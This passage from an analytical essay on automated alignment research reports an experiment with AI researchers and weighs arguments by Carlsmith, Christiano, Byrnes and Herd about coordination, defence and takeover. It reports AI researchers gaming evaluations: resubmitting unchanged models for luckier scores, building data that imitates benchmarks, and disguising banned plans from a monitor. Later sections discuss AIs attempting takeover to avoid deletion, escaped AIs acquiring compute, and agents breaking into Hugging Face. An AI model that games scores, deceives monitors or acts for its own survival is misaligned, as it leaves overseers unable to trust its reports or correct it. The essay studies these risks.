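| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B (Allen Institute for AI) |

#### How the AI researchers worked

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the existing literature. Five AI researchers, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an AI researcher did the following:

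1. It read the survey and the results so far, searched the web, and ranked a few possible methods.
2. It described its preferred method in a short paper before it had any results.
3. It submitted the code to a monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, which checked for forbidden shortcuts.
4. It trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single high-end chip.
5. It sent the trained model to a separate evaluator and posted the score and code to a forum that all five could read.

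The rules barred the AI researchers from training on benchmark data or copying a stronger model's behaviour, so any improvement had to come from the method itself. Seventy-four percent of the methods used text that the model being retrained had written.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

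A model that rose from 40% to 70% would get 0.5, because it closed half the gap to a perfect score. The evaluator combined the three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so a method that did nothing for one benchmark scored zero overall, even if it did well on the others. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly weakened the model in tests of general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

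#### What they achieved

The AI researchers improved the scores for all ten failures. In every case, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the AI researchers had never seen. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The retrained models behaved better than the originals in almost every comparison.

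The methods reduced the failures without eliminating them. For sycophancy, the full team closed only 23% or 29% of the gap, depending on the comparison. When its members could not read one another's results, the team closed 17% instead of 23%, although Chen and colleagues ran each version only once.

They also recruited 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had each published on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The AI researchers' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

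The comparison favoured the AI, though. The humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results and couldn't revise them, whereas the AI figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which benefited from luck. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while also passing the tests of general ability. On the other four, the AI needed an average of 8.6 hours to outperform the humans. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest a division of labour in which people choose the tests, AI searches for promising methods, and people refine them.

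The difference in cost is easier to interpret. An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while the humans earned $150 an hour. Five AI researchers working for the full 48 hours would cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips for training. The AI researchers did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs in which they chose their own direction.

Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs of their AI researchers and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the AI researcher resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. Some runs fell into more than one category. None of these attempts became a method that Chen and colleagues reported. The low rate is fairly reassuring about these AI researchers, but it includes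 only the cheating that the monitor could recognise. As Chen and colleagues point out, their AI researchers weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and a system more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring itself.

### Moving a method to another model and to another company

Chen and colleagues next applied their selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large as the ones the AI researchers had worked with, and the improvements held up. The team reran the same training program on the larger models and transferred nothing directly from the small ones. This result is useful because testing hundreds of methods on a small model takes little compute. But the larger model used for deception, at 4.5 times the size of Gemma-2-2B, has only about 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the most capable systems.

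Two other tests came closer to real use. In one, a dozen AI researchers spent a week on a 32-billion-parameter model and another dozen on a 72-billion-parameter model. They reduced all ten failures together. In the other, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 could choose only the training data. After about 60 hours, it had raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Leike's plan needs this arrangement, in which a weaker system helps align a stronger one. But the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the scores cover only the ten failures.

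The models in the table came from five developers, none of them Anthropic. So AI researchers at one company found ways to improve other companies' models, quickly and without a stronger model to copy, and the code is public. These methods are about as easy to pass on as an alignment method could be, and if cost and secrecy were the only obstacles to adoption, they should spread widely.

But those five developers weren't involved in the experiment. Chen and colleagues could retrain the models because anyone can download them. Their results provide no evidence about whether Meta or Alibaba would use the methods in its next release, or would keep using them if they weakened something customers cared about. The team also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks, which is where Pachocki expects such methods to fail.

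### The deferral objection step by step

The deferral objection grants that the research works and that someone finds a reliable method. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Several developers become able to automate AI research at about the same time.
2. Each one decides for itself how to divide its AI labour between safety and capability.
3. Competition pushes them to spend most of it on capability.
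4. A single developer that neglects safety can cause a catastrophe.
5. Automated alignment research therefore cannot end the danger unless developers also coordinate, and the plan leaves that for later.

MIRI uses this argument to support a halt to development, but someone could accept every step and favour a different kind of coordination.

#### Whether developers arrive together

Chen and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the claim that research automation will reach several developers at once. The team used a commercial model and published its code, so other companies could run something similar. They could also apply the method to capability benchmarks instead of safety ones, and it might work better there. The experiment needed a clear score, and Carlsmith observes that much of capabilities research is judged only by whether a number went up.

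However, a company may keep its best models for its own use, and a large enough lead would let it slow down alone. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this "burning a lead" and points out that it provides no more time than the length of the lead. A careful developer could avoid the objection for a while if it were several years ahead, but not if it were only three months ahead. The leading developer also may not be careful.

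#### How much AI labour alignment would need

A simplified model gives an idea of how much AI labour would have to go to alignment. Suppose that all developers together have a fixed supply of AI researchers and put a share *s* of it into alignment and the rest into capability. Alignment needs *A* units of work, and building a dangerous system needs *C* units. Alignment finishes first if

*A* ÷ *s* < *C* ÷ (1 − *s*), or equivalently *s* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *C*).

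If solving alignment takes as much work as building the dangerous system, alignment finishes first only if it gets more than half of the world's automated research. One conscientious company can't supply that much. Suppose five companies of equal size are automating research, and one gives 90% of its AI labour to alignment while the other four give 5% each. Alignment then gets only 22% of the total, so it finishes first only if it takes less than about 28% as much work as building the dangerous system.

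Nobody knows how much work alignment and capability research will each need. If alignment needed three times as much work as capability, 75% of the labour would have to go to it, but if it needed only a nineteenth as much, 5% would do. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because the harder failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and researchers may need many long runs to measure them. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* attributes a related concern to Nate Soares of MIRI, who thinks some necessary parts of alignment research may be very hard to speed up in calendar time. But capability research may need much larger training runs, so a shortage of chips could slow it more than alignment research.

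The model is probably too strict in one respect, because it treats everyone's work as pooled. Companies that publish their alignment research do pool it, but they keep much of their capability research secret and duplicate one another's efforts. Alignment research then only has to outpace capability research at the fastest single project, rather than at all of them combined.

Even a company that wants to do the right thing may not solve alignment soon enough. Suppose its AI could solve alignment in two years but could build a superintelligence in 18 months. The solution helps only if the company waits the extra six months before building the superintelligence. If a rival is three months behind and does not wait, it will build one after 21 months, three months before the solution is ready. The company can finish its alignment research in time only if the rival waits too.

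#### What one holdout can do

A single holdout does much less harm to the research than to its application. If four equal companies each give 70% of their AI labour to alignment and a fifth gives nothing, the overall share is still 56%. The four can do the work without the fifth, and the fifth can read their results without contributing. But each company must apply the method to its own systems itself. In the earlier example, the total risk was still 23% when four of the five developers used the method.

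The objection is therefore most convincing as a claim about adoption. It also depends on the holdout being close to the frontier, because the others would have time to prepare for one that was years behind.

The objection also holds that postponing coordination makes it harder. This has some merit, because if governments and companies wait until AI can do the research, they may have only months to reach an agreement while capabilities are advancing unusually fast. Carlsmith, who supports automation, acknowledges in his first essay on the subject that people are right to be sceptical of racing to the brink and promising to stop at the last moment. He adds that restraint now could make restraint later easier, because governments and companies would have built coalitions and practised working together by then.

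### The reply that automation solves a different problem

Supporters can answer that they proposed automating alignment research because human research is too slow, and that it is unfair to blame the plan for failing to make companies cooperate, which it was never meant to do. Carlsmith argues that AI labour may massively accelerate work on capabilities, and that if alignment work still depends on "slow, scarce humans", the result is probably a disaster. Automating alignment research lets it keep pace.

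This reply is mostly right about the history. OpenAI listed governance separately in 2023, and Carlsmith insists on restraint throughout. Leike did not discuss coordination in 2022, but he did not claim to have dealt with it either. Accepting this reply also means accepting the objection's conclusion. If the plan was never meant to secure cooperation, something else must secure it, and anyone who presents automated research as a complete plan for surviving superintelligence has left out a necessary part.

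The better defence is that automation makes the coordination problem smaller. In the example above, the developers had to hold back for six months, but if humans working alone needed ten years to solve alignment, they would have to hold back for eight and a half years. Six months is much easier to ask of a competitor, and some leading developers could do it alone. Carlsmith is pessimistic about long global pauses, which is why he thinks the success of automation matters so much when only a little restraint is possible. Automation shortens the wait by less if it also brings superintelligence closer. If the same AI researchers cut the time to superintelligence from 18 months to six, the developers would have to hold back for 18 months and would have only six months to agree to it.

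A company might use the plan as a reason to keep racing now, on the grounds that automated researchers will sort out safety later. Carlsmith himself worries that the idea of using AI for safety could provide cover for dangerous development, make people complacent, and draw attention away from restraint. Automating alignment research doesn't require any of this, but if a company did use the plan this way, the deferral objection would apply to that company, whatever Leike or Carlsmith intended.

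### Using AI labour for coordination

Carlsmith's more ambitious reply is to use AI on the coordination problem itself. His *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes two feedback loops. In the AI capabilities feedback loop, better AI systems help developers build still better ones. In the AI safety feedback loop, people use currently safe AI systems to become better at handling AI, which lets them safely use more capable systems to improve further. The aim is for the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capabilities loop.

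Alignment research is one way to drive the safety loop, and Carlsmith thinks it is the most important. It increases what he calls safety progress, the ability to build more capable AI safely. He also wants AI labour to improve risk evaluation and capability restraint. Risk evaluation is the ability to tell how dangerous a further step would be. AI systems could improve it by designing and running safety tests, examining developers' arguments that their systems are safe, and making forecasts that people can score for accuracy. To improve capability restraint, AI systems could act as negotiators, look for deals that benefit both sides, and design ways for each side to check that the other is keeping its word. They could also help develop chips that report how their owners are using them and inspections that don't expose trade secrets, and help governments write better regulations and export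 controls.

Carlsmith contrasts his approach with the search for a single pivotal act. He suggests that many small improvements by different people and AI systems could add up to a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". This resembles Critch's pivotal process, but AI systems do more of the work.

This reply addresses the deferral objection because it gives developers something to do about coordination before the research is finished. But Carlsmith presents these uses as possibilities, and has no trial of AI negotiators comparable to Chen and colleagues' trial of AI researchers. Whether the help would be enough depends on why developers fail to cooperate.

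#### Which obstacles AI could remove

In his later essay on restraint, Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. Each believes the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. To compare the options, suppose a country assigns a value of 1 to surviving with itself in charge, 0 to extinction, and *m* to surviving and sharing power with its rival.

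If its rival rushes, the country should rush too. Rushing gives it a 50% chance of the outcome it values at 1, while waiting gives it a 40% chance of living under its rival, which it values less. But if its rival waits, rushing is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.9*m*, so waiting is better if *m* is more than about 0.56. If *m* is 0.7, for example, waiting is worth 0.63.

So each country wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing, no matter what the other does. Carlsmith thinks people too readily assume that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. He says it could be a stag hunt, but doesn't claim to know that it is.

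In a stag hunt, AI labour could help a great deal. Both countries already want to wait, and each only needs to be confident that the other is waiting. Better inspections and more reliable chip monitoring would give them that confidence.

A country that thinks the risk of extinction is close to zero rushes whatever its rival does, because it compares a value of 1 for winning with a value of *m* for sharing power. Better inspections can't help, since it has no wish to wait. Carlsmith recognises that such a country fits neither of the two games, because it would not want an agreement under which everybody slowed down. Forecasts and experiments might change its mind, and automated alignment research could help by producing evidence of danger. But human specialists already disagree widely about the same evidence, and a government may be especially reluctant to believe a warning from a rival's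 AI.

A country may also accept the risk and rush anyway because it values shared power at less than 0.56. AI negotiators could help by finding a deal it likes better, which would raise *m*. If no such deal exists, only enforcement is left. Carlsmith lists enforcement, even by military force, among the possible uses of AI and considers it one of the scariest.

#### Whether the help would come in time

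The wider reply also faces a difficulty that the deferral objection raised about research. Someone has to decide to use AI labour for negotiation and forecasting when it could instead improve the company's products. Carlsmith lists inadequate investment among his main practical concerns. He also fears that AI may be able to automate capability research much earlier than the work that safety needs, or that too little time will remain once it can help. A commenter on the essay objected that humanity's survival depends on everybody's levels of safety and capability, while Carlsmith's diagrams show only one developer. Carlsmith answered that he had discussed multiple actors in an earlier essay and had kept the diagrams simple on purpose. That choice is reasonable, but it leaves the problem of a single holdout out of the diagrams.

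Carlsmith hopes that developers can make use of a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI systems can radically improve safety but cannot yet overpower humanity. Anyone with only a limited ability to slow down should do so in this range, where each extra month of AI labour is most valuable. But staying there requires restraint, and if several developers have similar capabilities, they all have to hold back at the same time, so they would need some coordination before AI could help them coordinate.

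Carlsmith suggests that AI may become useful for coordination at a lower level of capability than it needs for alignment research. Developers and governments could then begin using it for inspections, forecasts and draft agreements before the most dangerous part of the race, without waiting for an automated alignment researcher. However, AI would speed up only part of the process. It could draft a treaty overnight, but legislators would still have to ratify it and inspectors would still have to gain access to sites.

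## Paul Christiano's proposal that aligned systems reduce the danger step by step

Developers could use aligned AI systems to make the world safer before governments agree on a treaty, which may take years. Paul Christiano (2022) proposes roughly this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky, who thinks that only one very powerful "pivotal act" can end the danger. Christiano considers the whole notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned systems could greatly reduce the risk through many contributions, even if none of them is decisive.

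Christiano uses "alignment" to mean something closer to obedience than to good values. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called an AI "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its users want it to do.

### Three ways to shorten the risk period

#### Advancing alignment research

An aligned AI can help researchers align its successor. Christiano expects AI systems to propose ideas, spot problems with them and suggest changes well before they can double the pace of AI research. He thinks that by the time they can double it, they will also greatly speed up work on alignment. People should be able to check much of this work, he argues, because in almost every field it is far easier to verify a good idea than to think of one.

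The proposal assumes that AI becomes useful for alignment before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Chen and colleagues' experiment provides some support for this but doesn't show how long the useful period will last. Developers who ignore the results are as dangerous as before, so the proposal also needs ways to persuade them or limit the damage they can do.

#### Demonstrating the danger

A developer who doubts the danger might take it seriously after seeing it demonstrated. For example, researchers could use aligned systems to help build a test in which a model behaves well under supervision but acts against its operators when given evidence that nobody is watching. Christiano doesn't describe a particular demonstration, but he thinks people can study this kind of deception before any AI can use it to take over.

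Misaligned systems may also supply the evidence themselves. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* argues that if an AI wants to survive and expects its developer to delete it, it has a reason to attempt a takeover even if it will probably fail. An AI might also try too early because it overestimates its chances. The post therefore concludes that people will plausibly face threats from AI systems weaker than humanity before stronger ones.

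Either kind of evidence must arrive while AI can reveal the danger but can't yet cause the harm, and early enough for people to respond. Christiano isn't confident that this will happen. He expects no strong consensus until AI already poses a meaningful existential risk each year. In 2019 he put the chance that humanity would rise to a new, very high-stakes challenge at about 50%, and the COVID-19 pandemic lowered his confidence.

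Two commenters on his post drew different lessons from the COVID pandemic. One pointed out that governments' early responses ranged from highly incompetent to quite competent, so a bad response to AI is not inevitable. The other replied that COVID was the easier problem, because governments had seen similar diseases before, masks and border closures were cheap, and a virus can't plan against the people fighting it. Events in 2026 give some support to the second commenter, because a demonstration can convince a government that AI is dangerous without giving it any reason to trust its rival. Bessent ruled out a pause because of China even after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

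#### Taking up the free energy

The remaining mechanism is to consume what Christiano calls "free energy". Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, explains the term in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), his essay on sudden AI takeoff. He defines it as unexploited opportunities that an AI might use to gain power and influence, such as profitable business that nobody has taken up, unsecured chips, and people whom nobody has protected from manipulation by AI.

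Suppose an unaligned AI escapes from its developer with no money. If it is the only AI that can do skilled work online, it can undercut human workers, rent chips with its earnings, run more copies of itself and earn more. But if millions of aligned systems already do that work, they will have driven the price of the work down to little more than the cost of running an AI, and driven up the price of chips. The escaped AI can perhaps still earn enough to keep running, but it can't grow explosively.

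Competition won't remove every opportunity for a misaligned AI because, as Byrnes points out, free energy depends on an AI's motives. For example, only an AI that doesn't care about human welfare would see an opportunity in extorting people by threatening them with a weapon. Aligned AIs will never use up such opportunities by taking them, so someone has to remove them by deliberately protecting the possible victims.

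The amount of free energy also depends on how capable an AI is. A world with no easy openings for an AI of human ability may have many for a superintelligence, so aligned systems must reach each new level of ability before unaligned ones, or at about the same time. Christiano thinks this is realistic because he expects AI to improve gradually. He argues that AI will improve itself by doing research much as people do, and that training rewards impressive results, which makes it hard for a system to conceal its abilities until a decisive moment. He expects that by the time any AI can overpower humanity with some exotic technology, slightly weaker systems will either have killed people in more ordinary ways or have radically advanced human research.

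Change that is "gradual" in Christiano's sense could still be fast. He thinks AI will probably go from having a large impact on the world to making it unrecognisable within years, with a real chance that it will take only months. When he wrote this, he put the probability of a "singularity" at about 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. A commenter who expected it sooner replied that an early singularity would probably also be fast, with less competent governments, less progress on alignment and fewer useful warnings. If so, the three mechanisms would tend to fail together.

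### How defence changes the deferral objection

Christiano's proposal weakens one step of the deferral objection, although he was not answering it. The objection assumes that a single developer who neglects safety can cause a catastrophe, so every developer has to adopt the alignment method. If aligned systems are much stronger than a holdout's misaligned AI and already guard whatever it would need, that AI might be unable to destroy the world. Adoption would then have to be wide enough to support a good defence, but not universal. Pachocki's case for AI defences relies on the same idea.

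The approach would also frighten other countries less than a pivotal act would. As Christiano points out, a company powerful enough to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. They have less to fear from a company that repairs software and competes for customers. He still wants governments to act. He admits that effective restrictions on AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives them much better odds than Yudkowsky gives survival.

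A rough inequality shows what a successful defence requires. Let *r* be the combined strength of the aligned systems divided by the strength of the holdout's system. Let *u* be the share of the aligned systems' strength that people actually use for defence, and let *k* be the amount of defensive strength needed to stop one unit of attack. The defence holds if

*r* × *u* > *k*.

If the aligned systems are 20 times as strong as the holdout's and people devote a tenth of that strength to defence, the defence holds as long as stopping one unit of attack takes less than two units of defence. If they devote only 2%, stopping one unit of attack has to take less than 0.4 units of defence. A cautious company that uses its aligned AI only to study cancer and improve its products devotes none of that AI's strength to defence, so it does nothing to stop the holdout.

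### Why aligned systems might leave the world undefended

A comment under Christiano's post, apparently by Byrnes, gives three reasons why aligned systems might not consume the free energy that an unaligned one could use:

- People may not trust their AI enough. They might refuse to let it guard nuclear weapons systems or improve its own intelligence, whereas an out-of-control AI would not ask permission.
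- The best defence may be illegal, or may impose large costs now for uncertain benefits later. The comment imagines that the only workable protection against a self-replicating weapon is to release defensive machines that harm wildlife and cross national borders.
- The attacker may want something that no human wants. A defender can't get there first by doing the same thing, and preventing it may be much harder than doing it.

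Distrust and legal limits both reduce *u*, so these objections depend mostly on politics. They would apply even if defence were technically easy, but they could weaken if circumstances changed. A government that keeps AI out of its networks today might let it in after a serious attack, and better evidence that an AI is aligned would give people more reason to trust it. But permission may come too late, and even with permission, institutions can slow the defence. For example, scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine within days, but most of the world waited more than a year for a dose.

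The difference in aims affects *k*, the offence-defence balance. If attack takes far fewer resources than defence, no amount of political goodwill will fix the problem. In an earlier essay, Christiano explored whether aligned systems could "steal" an unaligned system's strategies and gain influence by the same means. The comment praises that essay but draws the opposite conclusion, because copying an attacker's methods doesn't help a defender who wants the target to survive.

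The comment acknowledges limited knowledge of the balance between attack and defence in any particular field, but raises the concern that an attacker can choose whichever of many fields has the weakest defence. If there were ten fields, and the defence had an independent 95% chance of holding in each, it would have about a 60% chance of holding in all ten. However, success in one field wouldn't necessarily end humanity. The attacker may also have to overcome the survivors and their AI systems, which would require several successes.

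Byrnes thinks this extra protection is slight. He believes AGIs could wipe out humans and build what they need to run the world themselves after very little preparation, and he refers readers to his 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* for the details. Neither side can settle this by experiment, since both are estimating what future technologies will make possible. But Christiano's proposal needs a reasonably favourable balance, and his post doesn't argue for one.

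### A late project with few resources

The defence can also fail because *r* is too small, and Byrnes's 2025 essay is most pessimistic on this point. He expects that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind today's chatbots, will never become superintelligent, and that someone will instead discover a learning algorithm that works more like the human brain. He guesses that a human-level AI of this kind could be trained on something like a single gaming graphics card. After the new approach first does something impressive, researchers might need no more than two years and 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence. Tens of thousands of actors around the world could then train such an AI.

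A careful coalition could run aligned LLMs on most of the world's chips and still lose to such a project, because those LLMs would be the older, weaker kind of system and the new kind might become superintelligent before anyone put it to use. Even if a careful group made the discovery, kept the algorithm secret and spent its whole lead on safety, Byrnes thinks it would realistically gain months rather than years. Monitoring large data centres would help little, because the project wouldn't need one.

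Byrnes considers the reply that weaker AGIs might first spread around the world for five years and take up the free energy. He answers that a superintelligence would still outbid or crush them when it arrived. More intermediate stages don't reassure him either, because he thinks at least one would still be a big enough jump to overwhelm everything before it.

How convincing this is depends on the number of stages. Suppose that ability increases 1,000-fold in total on the way to superintelligence. If that takes three steps, at least one of them must be tenfold or more. With five steps, at least one must be about fourfold or more, but with a hundred, every step could be as small as 7%. Byrnes is right that a few intermediate stages might not help much. Christiano expects something closer to a hundred small steps, in which case each new system would have only a slight advantage over the aligned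 systems already at work, which would greatly outnumber it.

Byrnes answers that smooth progress requires some slow-to-fix limitation that keeps AI below superintelligence but still lets it be impressive. He can't think of one for brain-like AI. In a note added in July 2026, he argues that the steady improvement of LLM algorithms, to the extent that it is real, comes from their reliance on data and computing power, and that brain-like AI would not share this reliance.

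He also anticipates a Christiano-style reply that companies would already have found such a profitable algorithm if it existed. He concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but points to the human brain as proof that an undiscovered algorithm exists. The brain does show that learning can be far more efficient than it is in today's AI. But the defence would fail if a small group could get from a first working version to superintelligence in two years, and the brain doesn't show that this is possible.

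Chen and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt Byrnes's low opinion of LLMs. In 2025 he predicted that LLMs would remain productivity tools, like search engines and programming software, and would not become autonomous researchers comparable to humans. A year later, the LLMs in the experiment were doing research on their own. They worked only on problems with clear scores, so they didn't show the conceptual originality that he thinks LLMs lack. But if LLMs keep improving, the aligned systems that a late project faces may be much stronger than he expects. His other claim, that a cheaper and more powerful kind of AI is yet to be discovered, could still be true, and he says he isn't sure he would care if LLMs discovered it.

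If Byrnes is right about all of this, most of Christiano's proposal fails. Byrnes thinks AI-assisted alignment research would come too late, because by the time brain-like AI could help with alignment, it would find inventing superintelligence much easier. He sees only two plausible ways to use AI for safety. People could use it for a pivotal act, or they could build very powerful AIs with good motives that do what they think best instead of simply following instructions. Such AIs could defend the world without waiting for permission, which removes the political limits on *u*. But people would need to solve value alignment first, and they would give up much of their power to overrule the AIs' mistakes.

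### When partial adoption is enough

The five-developer example can show how effective defence would have to be. Each adopter has a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, and each holdout has a 20% risk. Suppose now that the adopters' systems reduce the risk from each holdout to 10% or 5%.

| Who uses the method | Total risk with no defence | Defence cuts each holdout's risk to 10% | Defence cuts each holdout's risk to 5% |
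|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | 59% | 35% | 19% |
| The leader and one rival | 50% | 29% | 16% |
| The leader and two rivals | 38% | 21% | 12% |
| The leader and three rivals | 23% | 14% | 9% |
| All five | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Total risk is lower with two adopters and the stronger defence than with four adopters and no defence, so defence can make up for a good deal of missing adoption. Defence also helps most when adoption is low, although that is when there are fewest aligned systems to provide it.

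The figures in the right-hand column are realistic only if the adopters hold most of the world's AI capability, so which developers adopt the method matters more than how many do. The adopters' governments and customers would also have to let the aligned systems do defensive work before an attack, including in systems such as power grids and military networks, where people will be slow to trust them. Attack must not be overwhelmingly easier than defence in any field where a single successful attack would be fatal. Finally, outsiders must not be able to leap far ahead with a new method that needs few resources, because the adopters' lead in ordinary AI would then matter little.

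The adopters must remain safe as well. The 1% figure does not include the possibility that one of them deliberately orders an obedient AI to take over, which is the danger that Seth Herd raises in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*

Defence also has to keep getting better. If a single holdout has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance that it causes one within ten years is about 40%. If the defenders halve the yearly risk each year, starting from 5%, the ten-year chance is about 10%, and most of that risk falls in the first two years. They could do this by improving faster than the holdout, or by using the time they gain to persuade it to adopt the method. If the holdout improves faster than the defenders, their defence only delays the catastrophe.

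## Seth Herd's case that aligned AI in many hands is still dangerous

Suppose every developer correctly applies a method that makes its AI do what it is told. No AI would then attack humanity on its own initiative, but an owner could still order one to. Seth Herd, who works on alignment, argued in 2024 in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that this could be enough for a catastrophe. He thinks researchers can probably make AI obedient to a particular person or group, which he calls personal intent alignment, but he was unsure whether to keep helping them before he understood the consequences.

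### How obedient AI could lead to a first strike

Herd expects the first aligned systems to obey their owners, because people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to an average of everyone's. They also have a respectable technical reason, which is that an owner can correct an obedient AI when something starts to go wrong, so a mistake in aligning it need not be final. Herd admits that this advantage may be small, but thinks owners would still use it as an excuse to build the obedient AI they wanted anyway.

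Herd argues that the first owner of an AGI probably won't carry out a pivotal act. He expects AI to improve fairly slowly, so the first AGI would have no exotic technology for destroying every rival's chips. It would have to hack into existing projects, sabotage them, and monitor the world to prevent new ones. The attempt could fail or start a nuclear war, and a company's leaders might not dare to try. A government would be more likely to try, but its attempt would be more likely to escalate.

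One commenter added that such an act would be illegal and that AI companies show no sign of planning one. He also pointed out that the United States never blocked the Soviet atomic bomb project, although doing so might have preserved its nuclear monopoly. He thought nobody should be more than about 80% confident that the US government would stop every adversary's AI project in time.

If nobody acts, AGI spreads to more owners and eventually becomes capable of full recursive self-improvement, which means improving itself without human help. Herd includes physical work in this, so it requires robots about as capable as people, which he expects within ten years. Another commenter replied that early AGI would still need a large cluster of commercial chips, which is hard to hide, and expected at least two or three years of human-level AI before full self-improvement. Herd found this plausible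 but worried that those quieter years would make people complacent about letting AGI spread.

Herd thinks that sooner or later an owner will tell an AI to hide, build self-replicating factories, and keep improving until it has a working weapon. The AI could do this underground or, if necessary, far from Earth. Better network security wouldn't help much, because the AI would have left the network.

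A sceptical commenter answered that defenders can build self-copying factories too, so the balance between attack and defence needn't change. Herd replied that the worst owner would start first, because better people would be reluctant to turn the Moon, let alone the Earth, over to military production. If capacity doubles every two months, an owner who starts a year before an equal rival will have 64 times the rival's capacity, and will keep that ratio while both grow at the same rate. But if the rival notices and responds after two months, the attacker has only twice the rival's capacity and may face several rivals at once. Herd's scenario therefore depends heavily on how long an attacker can stay hidden.

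### The payoffs for two owners

Herd compares this situation to a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. He gives no payoffs, so the numbers here are invented. An owner gets 10 for ruling the world alone, 7 for a share of a peaceful world, 2 for surviving a war in which both sides attack, and 0 for losing to a rival that attacked first.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 7, B gets 7 | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
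| A attacks | A gets 10, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B waits, A does better by attacking, because 10 is more than 7. If B attacks, A still does better by attacking, because 2 is more than 0. B reasons the same way, so both attack and get 2, when both could have had 7 by waiting.

Repetition can rescue the players from an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that after each round there is a chance *d* of another, and that an owner who attacks once faces war in every later round. Waiting is then at least as good as attacking if

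7 ÷ (1 − *d*) ≥ 10 + 2*d* ÷ (1 − *d*),

which holds when *d* is at least 37.5%. Herd's scenario removes this protection, since a successful first attack leaves nobody able to retaliate.

The table assumes that an attack on a waiting rival always succeeds. If a failed attack leads to a war worth 2, attacking a waiting rival has a higher expected value than waiting only when the chance of success is above 62.5%. Anything that makes success less likely, such as early detection, could therefore keep even a ruthless owner from attacking a waiting rival.

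The table's payoffs also describe two ruthless owners, who each value ruling by conquest at 10. If both were more decent and valued it at 4, they would be in a stag hunt like Carlsmith's, and fear alone could start a war that neither wanted. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* gives a reason to expect such fear. States may not be able to tell when a rival's AI is about to become decisive, so they have an incentive to act before it does.

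A commenter on Herd's post hoped that the AIs would prevent this by giving every owner superhuman advice, including advice to cooperate if that was likely to turn out better for most of them. Herd agreed about the advice but wasn't sure that such a form of cooperation exists. These advisers, like the AI negotiators Carlsmith suggests, would be most useful in a stag hunt. If a ruthless owner was certain to win, an honest adviser would have to recommend attacking.

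Another commenter suggested sharing the wealth from AI so widely that everyone gains from peace. Herd thought this might keep a few AGI owners from attacking one another, and that they could then work together to stop AGI from spreading further. He didn't think sharing wealth would work if AGI kept spreading, because AGI would eventually reach teenagers and "other malcontents", who often attack for no rational reason.

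### Why the number of owners matters

Herd thinks humanity could survive for a while with a handful of superintelligences under different governments, but not indefinitely. A simple calculation illustrates why the number matters. If each of *n* controllers independently has a chance *r* of ordering an attack in any year, the chance that at least one of them does so within *T* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)^(*nT*).

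The table gives this chance over 20 years for two invented values of *r*.

| Controllers | 0.5% a year each | 0.05% a year each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 3% |
| 9 | 59% | 9% |
| 30 | 95% | 26% |

With thirty controllers, an attack is almost certain even though each is very unlikely to order one in any particular year. Making every controller ten times less likely to attack reduces the risk as much as having a tenth as many controllers. The number of controllers may also keep growing. If there are three in the first year and one more each year after that, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of ordering an attack, the chance of at least one attack over 20 years is 71%.

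These figures are the chances that someone orders an attack, so the chance of a catastrophe would be lower if defences often worked. The formula also treats the controllers as independent, but one controller's preparations could frighten others into attacking, or an alliance could deter several at once.

### Whether Herd's premises conflict

The most serious objection in the comments is that two of Herd's premises contradict each other. He says that a pivotal act would be difficult and that the first to attack would probably win. But an attack that wins and stops anyone else from building a rival AI is itself a pivotal act. If no such attack is feasible, the attacker can't stop someone else from building another AI and displacing it.

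Herd accepted that the same capabilities would make both possible. But he argued that an act can succeed and still be bloody and dangerous, so decent owners will put it off. Owners with more selfish plans will hesitate less to order it, so the least scrupulous owner tends to move first and control the future.

This answer removes the contradiction, because an owner may be able to do something but unwilling to do it. It also gives another reason to worry about having many owners. If one potential owner in twenty is ruthless enough to attack, a group of three has a 14% chance of including at least one ruthless owner, and a group of thirty has a 79% chance.

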